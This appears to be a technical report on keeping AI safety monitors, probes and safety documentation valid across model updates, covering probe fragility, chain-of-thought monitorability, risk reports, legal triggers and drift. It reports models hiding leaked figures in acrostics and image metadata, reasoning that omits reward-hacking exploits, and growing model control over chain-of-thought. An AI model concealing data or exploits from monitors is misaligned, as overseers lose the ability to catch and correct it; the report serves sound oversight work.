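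The percentages are less precise than the number of cells suggests, because many cells differ only in the layer or the sample used to train the probe, and the main comparison contains only eight distinct fine-tuned models. The LoRA figures average results from three kinds of training data, while the QLoRA figure comes from safety training alone, so QLoRA may not be inherently worse. In Bakker and Louizos's tests on Qwen2.5 7B, QLoRA did less damage than LoRA with 256 training examples and about as much with 512.

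The four monitors differed widely. The next table covers all the updates together.

| Monitor | Large drops | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false alarms | Median change in recall at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | −0.089 | −7 points | −14 points |
| Harmful prompts | 36% | −0.024 | −10 points | −9 points |
| High stakes | 21% | −0.014 | −12 points | −7 points |
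| Refusal-compliance | 8% | −0.005 | −3 points | −2 points |

The high-stakes monitor's AUC fell very little, but its recall at the strictest threshold fell by 12 points. The figures in the 1% column are rough because, in a test set with about 150 harmless prompts, only one or two score above that threshold.

Duan offers two reasons why the personal-information probes were so fragile. These probes detect a narrow detail of the text, which fine-tuning may displace more easily than a broad theme such as harm. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the model to remove personal information, which changed the activations the probes use. A landlord who fine-tunes a model to handle tenants' data more carefully could therefore break the probe meant to detect leaks of that data.

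Refusal-compliance monitors still need checks despite the good result, because a monitor that works after one round of fine-tuning can fail after the next. Bakker and Louizos also tested Qwen2.5 7B on the same set of prompts. After they fine-tuned it to refuse harmful requests, the AUC of ordinary probes fell by between 0.05 and 0.08.

### Moving the signal back

An update could lower a probe's AUC by erasing the information the probe relies on or by moving it. To find out which, Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so nearly all the information was still there. Safety fine-tuning with three different random seeds gave similar drops, which rules out a single unlucky run. Probes that used the model's response instead of the prompt lost even more AUC (0.082 compared with 0.030), so the problem is not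 limited to the last token of the prompt.

If the information has only moved, a developer can try to move it back without any new labels:

1. Collect ordinary prompts that are not in the monitor's test set.
2. Run each one through both versions and record the old activations *x* and the new activations *x′* at the monitored layer.
3. Fit a matrix *A* that brings *Ax′* as close as possible to *x* across all the prompts.
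4. Multiply each new activation by *A* before it reaches the unchanged probe, so that the score becomes *w* · *Ax′* + *b*.
5. Test the repaired monitor on labelled prompts.

In the two-dimensional example, *A* rotates the space back by 60 degrees, so the harmful prompts return to (2, 0) and the old probe reaches 0.92 again. The same matrix works for every probe at that layer.

Duan tried this realignment on 216 cells. The probe did not need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. The personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUC, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Random rotations made the probes much worse, as did matrices fitted to old and new activations from different prompts, so the repair depends on pairing activations from the same prompt.

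The standard for a repair was lenient. A probe passed if it regained half of its lost AUC or if its AUC rose above 0.70. Duan reports only AUC for the repairs, not recall at low false-alarm rates. The study also covered only small models and light fine-tuning. Full retraining, or a new generation of a model, could rearrange the activations in ways that no single matrix can undo. The method also needs the old version's activations, so a developer should record them on a set of alignment prompts before retiring a model.

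### Probes that use angles to shared examples

Bakker and Louizos designed a probe that does not depend on one model's coordinates. They choose 300 or 600 example inputs, called anchors, and run them through every model. For an input with activations *u* and an anchor with activations *v*, they calculate the angle

θ = arccos( *u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖) ).

The probe takes the list of angles to all the anchors as input, instead of the activations. The list has the same length in every model, and each position in it corresponds to the same anchor across models. Before computing the angles, Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one long vector so that they don't have to choose a layer. Moving the probe to a new model requires running the anchors through that model once, with no labels or further training.

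They tested transfer among six models on trivia and safety tasks, and among four on mathematics. Since several models could supply a probe, they picked the one that did best on the other models for which they had labels. Performance above chance is the AUC minus 0.5, and the transferred probes kept these average shares of it:

- 99% when predicting which option the model would choose in a multiple-choice question
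- 91% when predicting which option was correct
- 88% when predicting, from the first 128 tokens of a solution, whether the model would solve a mathematics problem
- 85% when detecting unsafe answers

On mathematics, the transferred probes did as well as ordinary probes trained directly on each model.

Transfer sometimes failed completely. On binary questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, every probe transferred to Llama 3.2 3B performed close to chance, although a probe trained on that model worked well. The averages also exclude separate tests on models outside the original groups, and some of those results were poor. On mathematics, probes transferred to GPT-OSS-20B had an AUC of 0.52, while one trained on the model itself reached 0.79. The AUC for detecting unsafe answers to one set of prompts fell to 0.63 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.58 on GPT-OSS-20B, though these estimates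 are rough because the newer models gave very few unsafe answers.

Transfer tended to fail on models that were bad at the task. A probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters worked almost perfectly on one with 70 billion, but a probe moved in the other direction performed near chance. The cause of the GPT-OSS failure is unknown. Developers can therefore move an anchored probe without labels, but they still need labelled examples from the new model to check whether it works.

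Recall fell more than AUC here too. In one safety test, the probe predicted the model's own verdict on whether its answer was safe. Transfer lowered the AUC from 0.998 to 0.890, and recall at a 10% false-alarm rate from 99.5% to 76%. A busy service would need a much lower false-alarm rate, since 10% would mean 100,000 false alarms for every million harmless requests.

To test updates to the same model, Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals, using LoRA or QLoRA. The table shows the range of average changes in AUC.

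| Probe | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.080 to −0.098 | −0.048 to −0.081 |
| Anchored, six layers joined | −0.033 to −0.042 | −0.001 to −0.012 |
| Anchored, one layer at a time | −0.040 to −0.074 | −0.065 to −0.130 |

On the larger model, single-layer anchored probes did worse than ordinary probes. Much of the benefit may therefore come from combining layers, but the comparison did not include an ordinary probe trained on all six.

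Real updates must do more than rotate the whole space, unlike the update in the rotation example. If rotation were the only change, recomputing the anchors with the updated model would leave every angle unchanged and protect the probe. But recomputing them did not reliably help the six-layer probes, and in one setting it increased the loss from 0.036 to 0.065.

### A procedure for rechecking monitors

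How thorough a recheck has to be depends on what changed.

| Change | First step | If recall has fallen |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization or new serving software | Spot-check the most fragile probes | Check all of them |
| New system prompt or prompt format | Spot-check probes and thresholds | Reset thresholds, then retrain |
| Any fine-tuning, including LoRA | Check every probe | Realign, then retrain if necessary |
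| New model or architecture | Treat every old probe as untested | Train new probes; use an anchored probe in the meantime if it passes |

Quantization can make probes less accurate, so it needs at least a spot check. In Bakker and Louizos's tests, compressing Qwen2.5 3B to 4 bits lowered the AUC of ordinary probes by 0.036 on average, mostly at one layer. They also found that a shorter prompt format made probes less accurate, even with the same weights.

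When time is short, the first monitors to check are those whose failure would do the most harm and those whose subject the update dealt with. Probes for narrow details come next. Duan also trained a program to predict large drops in accuracy from facts available before any retest, such as the kind of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. When 30% of the cells could be checked, the program's ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives. For a model outside its training data, the program was barely better than a table of past averages, so a small organisation loses little by keeping such a table instead.

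The check should begin with the old threshold, which shows how the live monitor is behaving now. Testers then reset the threshold to give a false-alarm rate that reviewers can handle, and compare recall with its level before the update. If a service receives a million harmless requests a day and its reviewers can read 1,000 false alarms a day, the rate has to be 0.1%. Even 10,000 harmless test prompts would then produce only about ten false alarms, so testers need a large sample, which ordinary traffic can supply. Harmful examples are scarcer, and with 100 of them a measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

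If recall has fallen, the developer should try realignment first because it takes the least work. If that does not restore recall to its earlier level, the developer should label examples from the new version and retrain the probe. If the retrained probe also fails, the new version may no longer hold the information in a form that a linear probe can use, and the developer needs a different kind of monitor. The configuration record should include the matrix, the threshold and the probe's version.

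Only someone with access to the activations can do any of this, so the city with the housing chatbot cannot check probes on a Claude model. But if its approval relies on Anthropic's monitors, it can ask Anthropic to report their recall after each update.

### When the reasoning disappears

An update can also remove what a monitor depends on. Many developers use a second AI model to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that this gives overseers a way to spot an intent to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity may be fragile. The paper asked developers to consider how their decisions affect whether a model's reasoning can be monitored.

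OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra shows that reasoning became harder to monitor within one generation. The company tested monitors on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol using tasks for which it knew the right verdict. In some, it planted a hint and asked a monitor whether the hint had changed the model's answer. A monitor that saw only the reasoning did worse on Astra at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when both models reasoned at length. It remained in two tests because Astra justified its answer as if it had reached it independently, when the planted material had influenced it. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI did not intend the sparser reasoning.

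Monitors given only the models' actions and final answers did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of this was a real gain, since Astra more often acknowledged the hint in its answers. Another part came from a test in which both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Sol hid them in acrostics and image metadata while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments. That part was not a real gain, and a later version may hide the figures better. Monitors given everything generally did worse on Astra.

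Models are also gaining control over what their reasoning shows. OpenAI's March 2026 paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a test of whether a model can follow a rule while it reasons, such as avoiding certain words. By September, OpenAI found that Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. A safety argument based on the March result was out of date within six months. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had even stronger control, which nobody knew at its release because the test did not yet exist.

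Several ordinary kinds of progress can make models harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models which predict text better after their first stage of training can do more without written reasoning, as can models with certain new architectures. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI measured these two abilities as stand-ins for monitorability. It calls them imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with text prediction.

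Training that scores a model's reasoning can directly make that reasoning less revealing. Cheng quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run in which the model learned to exploit the scoring instead of doing the task properly. The share of these exploits that its reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of exploits stayed roughly constant.

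Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, and concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers act. They describe more than twenty ways this could happen. For example, future models might store memories as vectors instead of text, keep changing their weights between sessions, or reason entirely in their activations. The experts disagreed about whether that last design will become dominant. Taylor and colleagues regard probes and other internal methods as a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses in other forms of oversight.

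These conclusions rest largely on expert judgement, but measurements are now consistent with them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening in AISI's tests of unreleased models. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that some losses could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of these properties. Jordan Taylor recommends studying which monitors are likely to fail together. This matters here because a single round of training could both shorten a model's reasoning and move the signal a probe uses.

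A matrix cannot restore reasoning that a model never wrote, so developers should measure monitorability at every update, as they would any other behaviour. They can run the old and new versions on tasks with known misbehaviour, at the reasoning setting the deployment uses, and count how often the monitor catches the misbehaviour and how often the reasoning is empty.

If the monitor catches less than before, a higher reasoning setting may help, as it did in most of the Astra tests. Developers can also rely more on monitors of actions, or delay the release. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but the system card does not specify the limit.

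More training may also repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The method uses neither labels nor a monitor, so it does not teach the model to satisfy a particular monitor. Monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less readable. But the method changes the weights, so a developer who uses it has to recheck the model's probes.

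## Updating documentation and deciding when to reassess

After an update, someone has to check which statements in the system's documentation still hold and decide whether the change requires reconsidering the system's approval. How hard this is depends on the claims in the documentation.

### What each document claims

| Document | What it claims | What makes it outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A model suits certain uses and reaches certain scores | A new version, or a use the card did not anticipate |
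| System card | The developer tested the model and its safeguards before release and got these results | Any later change to the weights, safeguards or settings |
| Risk report | Over a stated period, the developer's models posed a stated level of risk | Newer models, or faults that come to light later |
| Safety case | A structured argument shows that a system is safe enough for a particular use | The failure of any claim that the conclusion needs |

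A risk report can contain a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a chapter on the risk that its models act against the company's intentions in high-stakes settings. Its argument rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe, undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. The claim about misalignment is based partly on experience with earlier models and partly on tests of the current ones.

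These claims go out of date for different reasons. If a new model recognises more tests as tests, the test results become weaker evidence, but the experience with earlier models is unaffected. If a probe is out of date, the claim about safeguards needs new evidence even if the tests are sound. To maintain a safety case, a developer therefore lists the evidence behind each claim and the parts of the configuration it depends on. At each update, the developer marks the claims that have become weaker and checks whether the conclusion still follows.

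### A statement that was wrong before any update

Documentation can also be wrong when the model has not changed. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that these classifiers did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people with access generated around 133 million exchanges during that period.

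Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to elicit harmful answers, and 62 came from elsewhere. The August report downgraded the verdict Anthropic had given itself in February.

A team that reviews its documents only when a new model appears would not look for this kind of error. A safer routine is to test every access route on a schedule by sending harmless prompts that should trigger each safeguard.

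### Comparing successive documents

Readers can compare two documents from the same developer by marking each item as kept, changed or dropped and looking for the reason. The table does this for parts of Anthropic's cards for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and for its February and August risk reports.

| Item | Earlier | Later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release as Fable, with extra safeguards, and Mythos, with fewer | Card of 9 June | Card of 1 September | Kept |
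| Alignment risk | Very low, June | Low, September | Changed, two weeks after the August risk report made the same change |
| Safeguards on using the model to develop other frontier models | Card of 9 June | Same card, revised | Changed, with the reason and affected sections listed |
| Thresholds for AI research automation and for novel biological and chemical weapons | February report | August report | Changed, with a section on each |
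| Task-based tests of research automation | February report | August report | The best ones saturated and lost most of their value |

The last row comes from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the report. Because the thresholds changed, "below the threshold" means something different in August than it did in February.

The revision to the Fable 5 card is a good small example of keeping documentation current. When the safeguard changed, Anthropic updated the card's description of it, deleted a footnote that no longer applied, and marked some concerns about the model's welfare as relating to the earlier version. Anthropic also corrected ordinary mistakes, such as listing the wrong reasoning setting for Fable 5's best result on one benchmark.

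One document can also depend on another. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argued that the model showed no new concerning properties and was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had rated as posing very low alignment risk. Three weeks later, in the risk report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment to low. That rating also covers an unreleased model, so it does not show that the one for Fable 5 was wrong. But people relying on the Opus 5 card needed to know whether the comparison still supported the card's conclusion. A developer that relies on a conclusion from another document should record which document and version it came from, and recheck the argument when that document changes.

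### METR's check of the August report

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, and found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that accelerates AI research.

The public report put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but readers couldn't tell from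 it how close the estimate was to two.

The figure also went out of date quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists estimates of at least 1.5 in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in a Claude Haiku card, and about 1.9 in METR's analysis. Part of the rise to 1.9 came from adding unreleased models to the data rather than from faster progress. METR's interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

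METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal figures and staff interviews, but it reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points that mattered most.

Other reviewers had less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing. A review like this can show whether the conclusion follows from the stated evidence, but not whether the evidence is accurate. The distinction is useful because an argument can be weak even when its conclusion is right. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*,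 which covers the February edition, METR accepted the conclusion but found the support for it inadequate.

### A usable change record

A list of new features does not tell a reviewer which old claims survive. Suppose the city with the housing chatbot replaces Claude Opus 5.5 with a later model and adds a tool that reads tenants' rent balances. Its change record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
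|---|---|
| What changed | Model and one new tool; the hashes of the system prompt, advice documents and personal-data filter still match |
| Earlier claims that still hold | The advice documents are current as of 1 December; this depends only on the documents |
| Claims retested | Withholds personal details: 294 of 300 before, 291 of 300 now, with the same prompts and judge; 5 answers got worse and 2 got better |
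| Claims withdrawn | "The chatbot cannot see financial records" |
| Claims still without evidence | Withholds rent balances from other people; the tool stays off until a test exists |
| Who decided | Name and role, date, evidence seen, objections, and the next event that reopens the decision |

The city can carry a claim forward without retesting it only if the update changed nothing the claim depends on. Matching hashes show that the advice documents are unchanged, but claims about the filter's performance need retesting because a new model may phrase personal details in ways the filter misses.

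The retest shows no clear decline. The 90% interval for the change runs from about −2.5 to +0.5 points, so the city should record that any change is probably no larger than 2.5 points.

Withdrawn claims should stay in the record with the date they stopped being true. That date can be much earlier than the date of discovery, as it was with Anthropic's missing classifiers. An investigator looking at an old incident needs to know both what was true and what people believed at the time.

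### Legal triggers

Laws on AI updates apply to different organisations and ask different questions.

The EU AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety-relevant parts of medical devices. Providers must assess whether a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not plan for in that assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a modification. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not require a new assessment. Ferrario and Hatherley note that even an upgrade to a software library can trigger one if it affects compliance.

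The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of these duties for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Providers need to check which date applies to their system. The duties for medical devices would start after December 2026 under either timetable.

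The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, concerns the models underneath such products. It is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, whose developers submit a Model Report to the EU's AI Office. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe their justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Further training, new tools or a serious incident can provide such grounds. If the grounds come from a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the update before releasing the changed model. Each updated report includes a changelog that explains how and why the report changed. The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's underlying duties for these models in August 2026.

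California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information. Large developers that materially change their safety framework, for example by moving a risk threshold, must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

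The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission for changes that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes, how it will test them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. Congress created this route in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024.

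A hypothetical switch to Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, shows where the tests differ. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. In this example, a company sells an authorised medical device in Europe and the US. The device uses Fable 5.1 to read radiology reports and flag urgent patients, and the company wants to switch to 5.2.

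| Rule | Who has to act | Question | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The device company | Did it plan for this change, and does the change affect compliance? | New assessment if the change is unplanned and affects accuracy or oversight, once the duties apply |
| EU code of practice | Anthropic | Is this a new model, or does it undermine the existing risk justification? | A new or updated Model Report before release if either is true |
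| SB 53 | Anthropic | Is the model new or substantially modified? | Probably yes, so a report by the release date |
| FDA plan | The device company | Does the authorised plan cover replacing the model? | Switch if it does and the tests pass; otherwise check whether a new submission is necessary |

Anthropic could meet both of its duties on the day of release while the device company still had no evidence that the new model flags the right patients. If the company rewrites its system prompt so that the device flags fewer patients, both product rules may apply even though the two rules for Anthropic do not.

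These four tests also give different results when people learn something new about an unchanged system. Discovering that a safeguard has been off for months, for example, involves no release or planned change. Only the code of practice's test clearly applies, because it depends on whether the justification still holds.

### Release gates for deployers

Most updates fall outside the legal triggers for reassessment, so the organisation using the model must judge them itself. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a procedure for doing this before an update is deployed. The organisation first writes a "production contract", a list of required behaviours with measurable limits. It then groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause and runs each test several times. A "compatibility gate" compares each group's results with its limit and holds back the update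 if any group fails.

In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format all of its structured data correctly, and produce no security violations.

Chishti and colleagues tried the idea on seven Claude versions, from Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts about login functions, data checks and structured output, and ran each three to five times through Claude's website. Login and database code stayed fairly stable, but structured output did not. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata. Either change could break a program that expects a fixed format, even if the new model is better overall.

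The trial shows only that such tests can find relevant differences. The team compared models of different sizes as well as successive versions, and the website does not show the exact version or let users fix the settings. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test the next. The team suggests that an unannounced change to the infrastructure was the cause, but with so few runs the difference could be ordinary variation.

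They also chose their limits by intuition and acknowledge that calibrating them is an open problem. An acceptable model that passes 96% of database tests in the long run would still fail the "more than 95%" rule 37% of the time on a set of 100 independent tests. A bad model that produces insecure code in 5% of answers would get through 25 independent security tests without a violation 28% of the time. Deployers should therefore choose the number of tests together with the limit.

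Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose that banks suspend an AI agent as soon as a provider changes its underlying model. The bank would discard the old baseline and reinstate the agent only after a full validation. Nobody could waive this procedure for agents in the two highest risk tiers. A change to the system prompt would trigger the same procedure, and for the highest tier the software would check the prompt's hash at every use. An agent in that tier would need at least 500 recorded chains of reasoning for its new baseline, with people reviewing at least a tenth of them.

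When an agent fails validation, every agent that depends on it is blocked too. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten running. The simulation used synthetic data and no language model, so it shows that the blocking rule works as designed but not that it would catch harmful changes.

The rule would also be disruptive if all 17 agents used the same model, a case the simulation did not cover, because one update from the provider would suspend them all. If the update were a repair, suspension would stop the faulty system but also delay the fix. A bank that has pinned its old version can avoid much of this by validating the new version while the old one keeps working. Immediate suspension makes most sense when the provider has already replaced the old version and the agent can do serious damage, such as by executing trades. The rule does not address unannounced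 changes to a model that keeps the same name.

### Retesting or relying on old evidence

Repeating every test after every update would be the safest policy if testing took no time or money. Automated tests often take little of either, but expert attacks and outside reviews take weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so an organisation that needed three months for a full review would have fallen behind by the third release.

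Evidence from earlier models is better for supporting limits on a new model's abilities than claims about its behaviour. If experts found that a model could not help with a certain attack, a model that is weaker in every relevant skill probably can't either. Anthropic used this kind of comparison for Claude Sonnet 5, which it judged not to advance its capability frontier. Being weaker overall is not enough, because a model can still be stronger at the one skill that matters. A model's capability ranking also does not predict its dispositions. Sonnet 5 posed a higher alignment risk than earlier Sonnet models, though Anthropic still rated that risk very low.

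Developers can also state in advance which future models their evidence should cover. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 that also claimed to cover future models within a stated scope. This works like the FDA's plans, because the developer commits to limits before it knows which models it will have to apply them to. Without such limits, a team under pressure to release can find a reason why the last assessment still applies.

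Small losses can accumulate when each version is compared only with the one before. If a city accepts any update that lowers the rate of withheld details by no more than 3 points, five updates could lower it by 15 points without failing a check. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's November card presents alignment risk as a change (or "delta") from an earlier assessment. That format is efficient, but reviewers also need a comparison with the last fully assessed version.

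A reasonable compromise is to run all the tests that need few resources at every update, and to reuse earlier results from resource-intensive tests only with a written reason and an expiry date. A full reassessment is due when the developer trains a new generation of the model, when the system gains a dangerous tool or permission, or when the tests run at each update show a shift from the original baseline.

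### When the system's role changes

An approval can stop matching how a tool is used, even if the tool still passes every test. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach describes a tool that summarises documents until staff start using it to rank or screen them. In another example, a tool meant to support decisions ends up making them, because people defer to its output and sign off as a formality. The approval, audit trail and risk register entry all remain in order.

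Suppose staff begin asking the housing chatbot to summarise applications for public housing, and then deal first with the applicants whose summaries sound most urgent. The model, prompt and tools are the same, so the configuration record shows no change. But the system now affects who gets a home, and nobody has tested whether its summaries treat applicants fairly.

Erpenbach's remedy is a "functional continuity review", a periodic check that the system still influences the same decisions, with the same risks, as when it was approved. Erpenbach argues for the review but gives no data on how often systems' roles shift. Still, the check takes little effort. Instead of relying on what managers believe, organisations can count how often staff overrule the system, how long they spend on each case, and which other teams or programs receive its output. If staff overruled 12% of suggestions at approval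 and overrule 1% now, the system may have improved or people may have stopped checking it. A reviewer can find out which by giving staff some cases with known errors.

Ferrario and Hatherley list a move from decision support to automated decision as a change of intended purpose under the AI Act. But the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and the provider may never learn of a gradual change in one customer's office. Article 25 partly closes this gap by giving the provider's duties to an organisation that repurposes a system not classed as high-risk for a high-risk use. Deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits is such a use, so the city could take on these duties through a gradual change in practice that nobody formally approved.

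### When the system learns during use

Every procedure so far assumes that a system stays the same between updates. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers models whose weights change as people use them. A chatbot that remembers a user's name only looks up stored text, and its weights don't change. Some medical systems already learn during use, but Oxford AIGI judged in January 2026 that such continual learning had not arrived at scale for frontier models.

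Its main example is an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to write attack software. Users sometimes object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it gradually starts giving in to these objections. After six months, the results of its refusal test no longer match its behaviour. Nobody attacked it or released an update, so there is no obvious point at which to add an entry to the change record.

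Oxford AIGI suggests several responses, none of them fully developed. Developers could log what the model learns, keep the parts that support safe behaviour separate from those that learn, or give regulators continuous access. They could also set a drift bound, a limit on how far the system may move from its tested state before someone has to reassess it.

Ferrario and Hatherley provide a way to write such a bound. At time *t*, the developer measures several properties of the system, such as accuracy and robustness, and collects the results in a list *m*(*t*). A rule *L* turns each list into one of a few levels, so the system's level is

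*T*(*t*) = *L*(*m*(*t*)).

In their simplest example, accuracy is the only property, and the boundaries between levels are 0.68 and 0.9. A fall from 0.99 to 0.91 leaves the system in the top level, while a fall from 0.91 to 0.89 moves it down a level and triggers action. They prefer fixed levels because small fluctuations within a level don't set off alarms.

However, fluctuations close to a boundary can cause repeated alarms. If the boundary is 0.9 and a system's true accuracy is also 0.9, the standard error with 400 test cases is 1.5 percentage points, so an unchanged system would move between levels from one test to the next. Developers can reduce this by acting only when the whole confidence interval is below 0.9, and by requiring a clear recovery, say to 0.92, before they restore the higher level. For properties where a late alarm would be dangerous, they should instead act as soon as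 the interval touches the boundary.

A system that learns from every interaction may also learn from its tests, which makes frequent testing a problem. Developers can avoid this by copying the weights at regular intervals, testing the copy with learning switched off, and deleting it afterwards. The saved results also show when a decline began, which helps developers choose a version to restore.

These bounds could form part of the predetermined changes that the AI Act exempts from a new assessment, if the developer documents them beforehand. When copies of a system learn separately, as in the medical systems Hatherley and Sparrow discuss, each copy has to stay within the bounds on its own.

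## Keeping operators and reviewers informed across updates

Operators rarely consult documentation before each decision, so they may keep relying on habits they formed with the old version of a system even when the change record is complete.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, where the doctor still trusts it.

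### An experiment with a more accurate update

Bansal and colleagues tested this effect with paid online workers, who played a game with an AI called Marvin. Marvin labelled objects as defective or not, and for each one the worker could accept the label or have the game compute the right answer. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing the answer earned nothing.

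Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object. Workers could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. They could not learn the task itself, because the game generated the true labels at random. But Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern, such as being wrong about blue squares, and workers saw the result of each decision.

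After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group of workers, the pattern of mistakes stayed the same. Another group got a compatible update, after which Marvin made mistakes on only some of the objects it had previously got wrong, such as small blue squares. The last group got an incompatible update, which added mistakes on objects Marvin used to label correctly.

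Workers with the compatible update earned more than before. Among those with the incompatible update, earnings fell and then levelled off once they had learned the new pattern. They did worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%.

The game made this learning fairly easy. A related study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), found that workers learned an AI's mistakes most easily when they followed a short pattern without random exceptions. A chatbot's mistakes seldom follow such a simple pattern, so its users may take longer to relearn them.

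### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves old successes with a compatibility score:

*C* = (items that both versions get right) / (items that the old version got right).

Suppose the old version answers 80 of 100 items correctly and the new version answers 85. The new version fixes 10 of the old version's mistakes but gets 5 items wrong that the old version got right. It therefore keeps 75 of the old version's 80 correct answers, for a score of about 94%.

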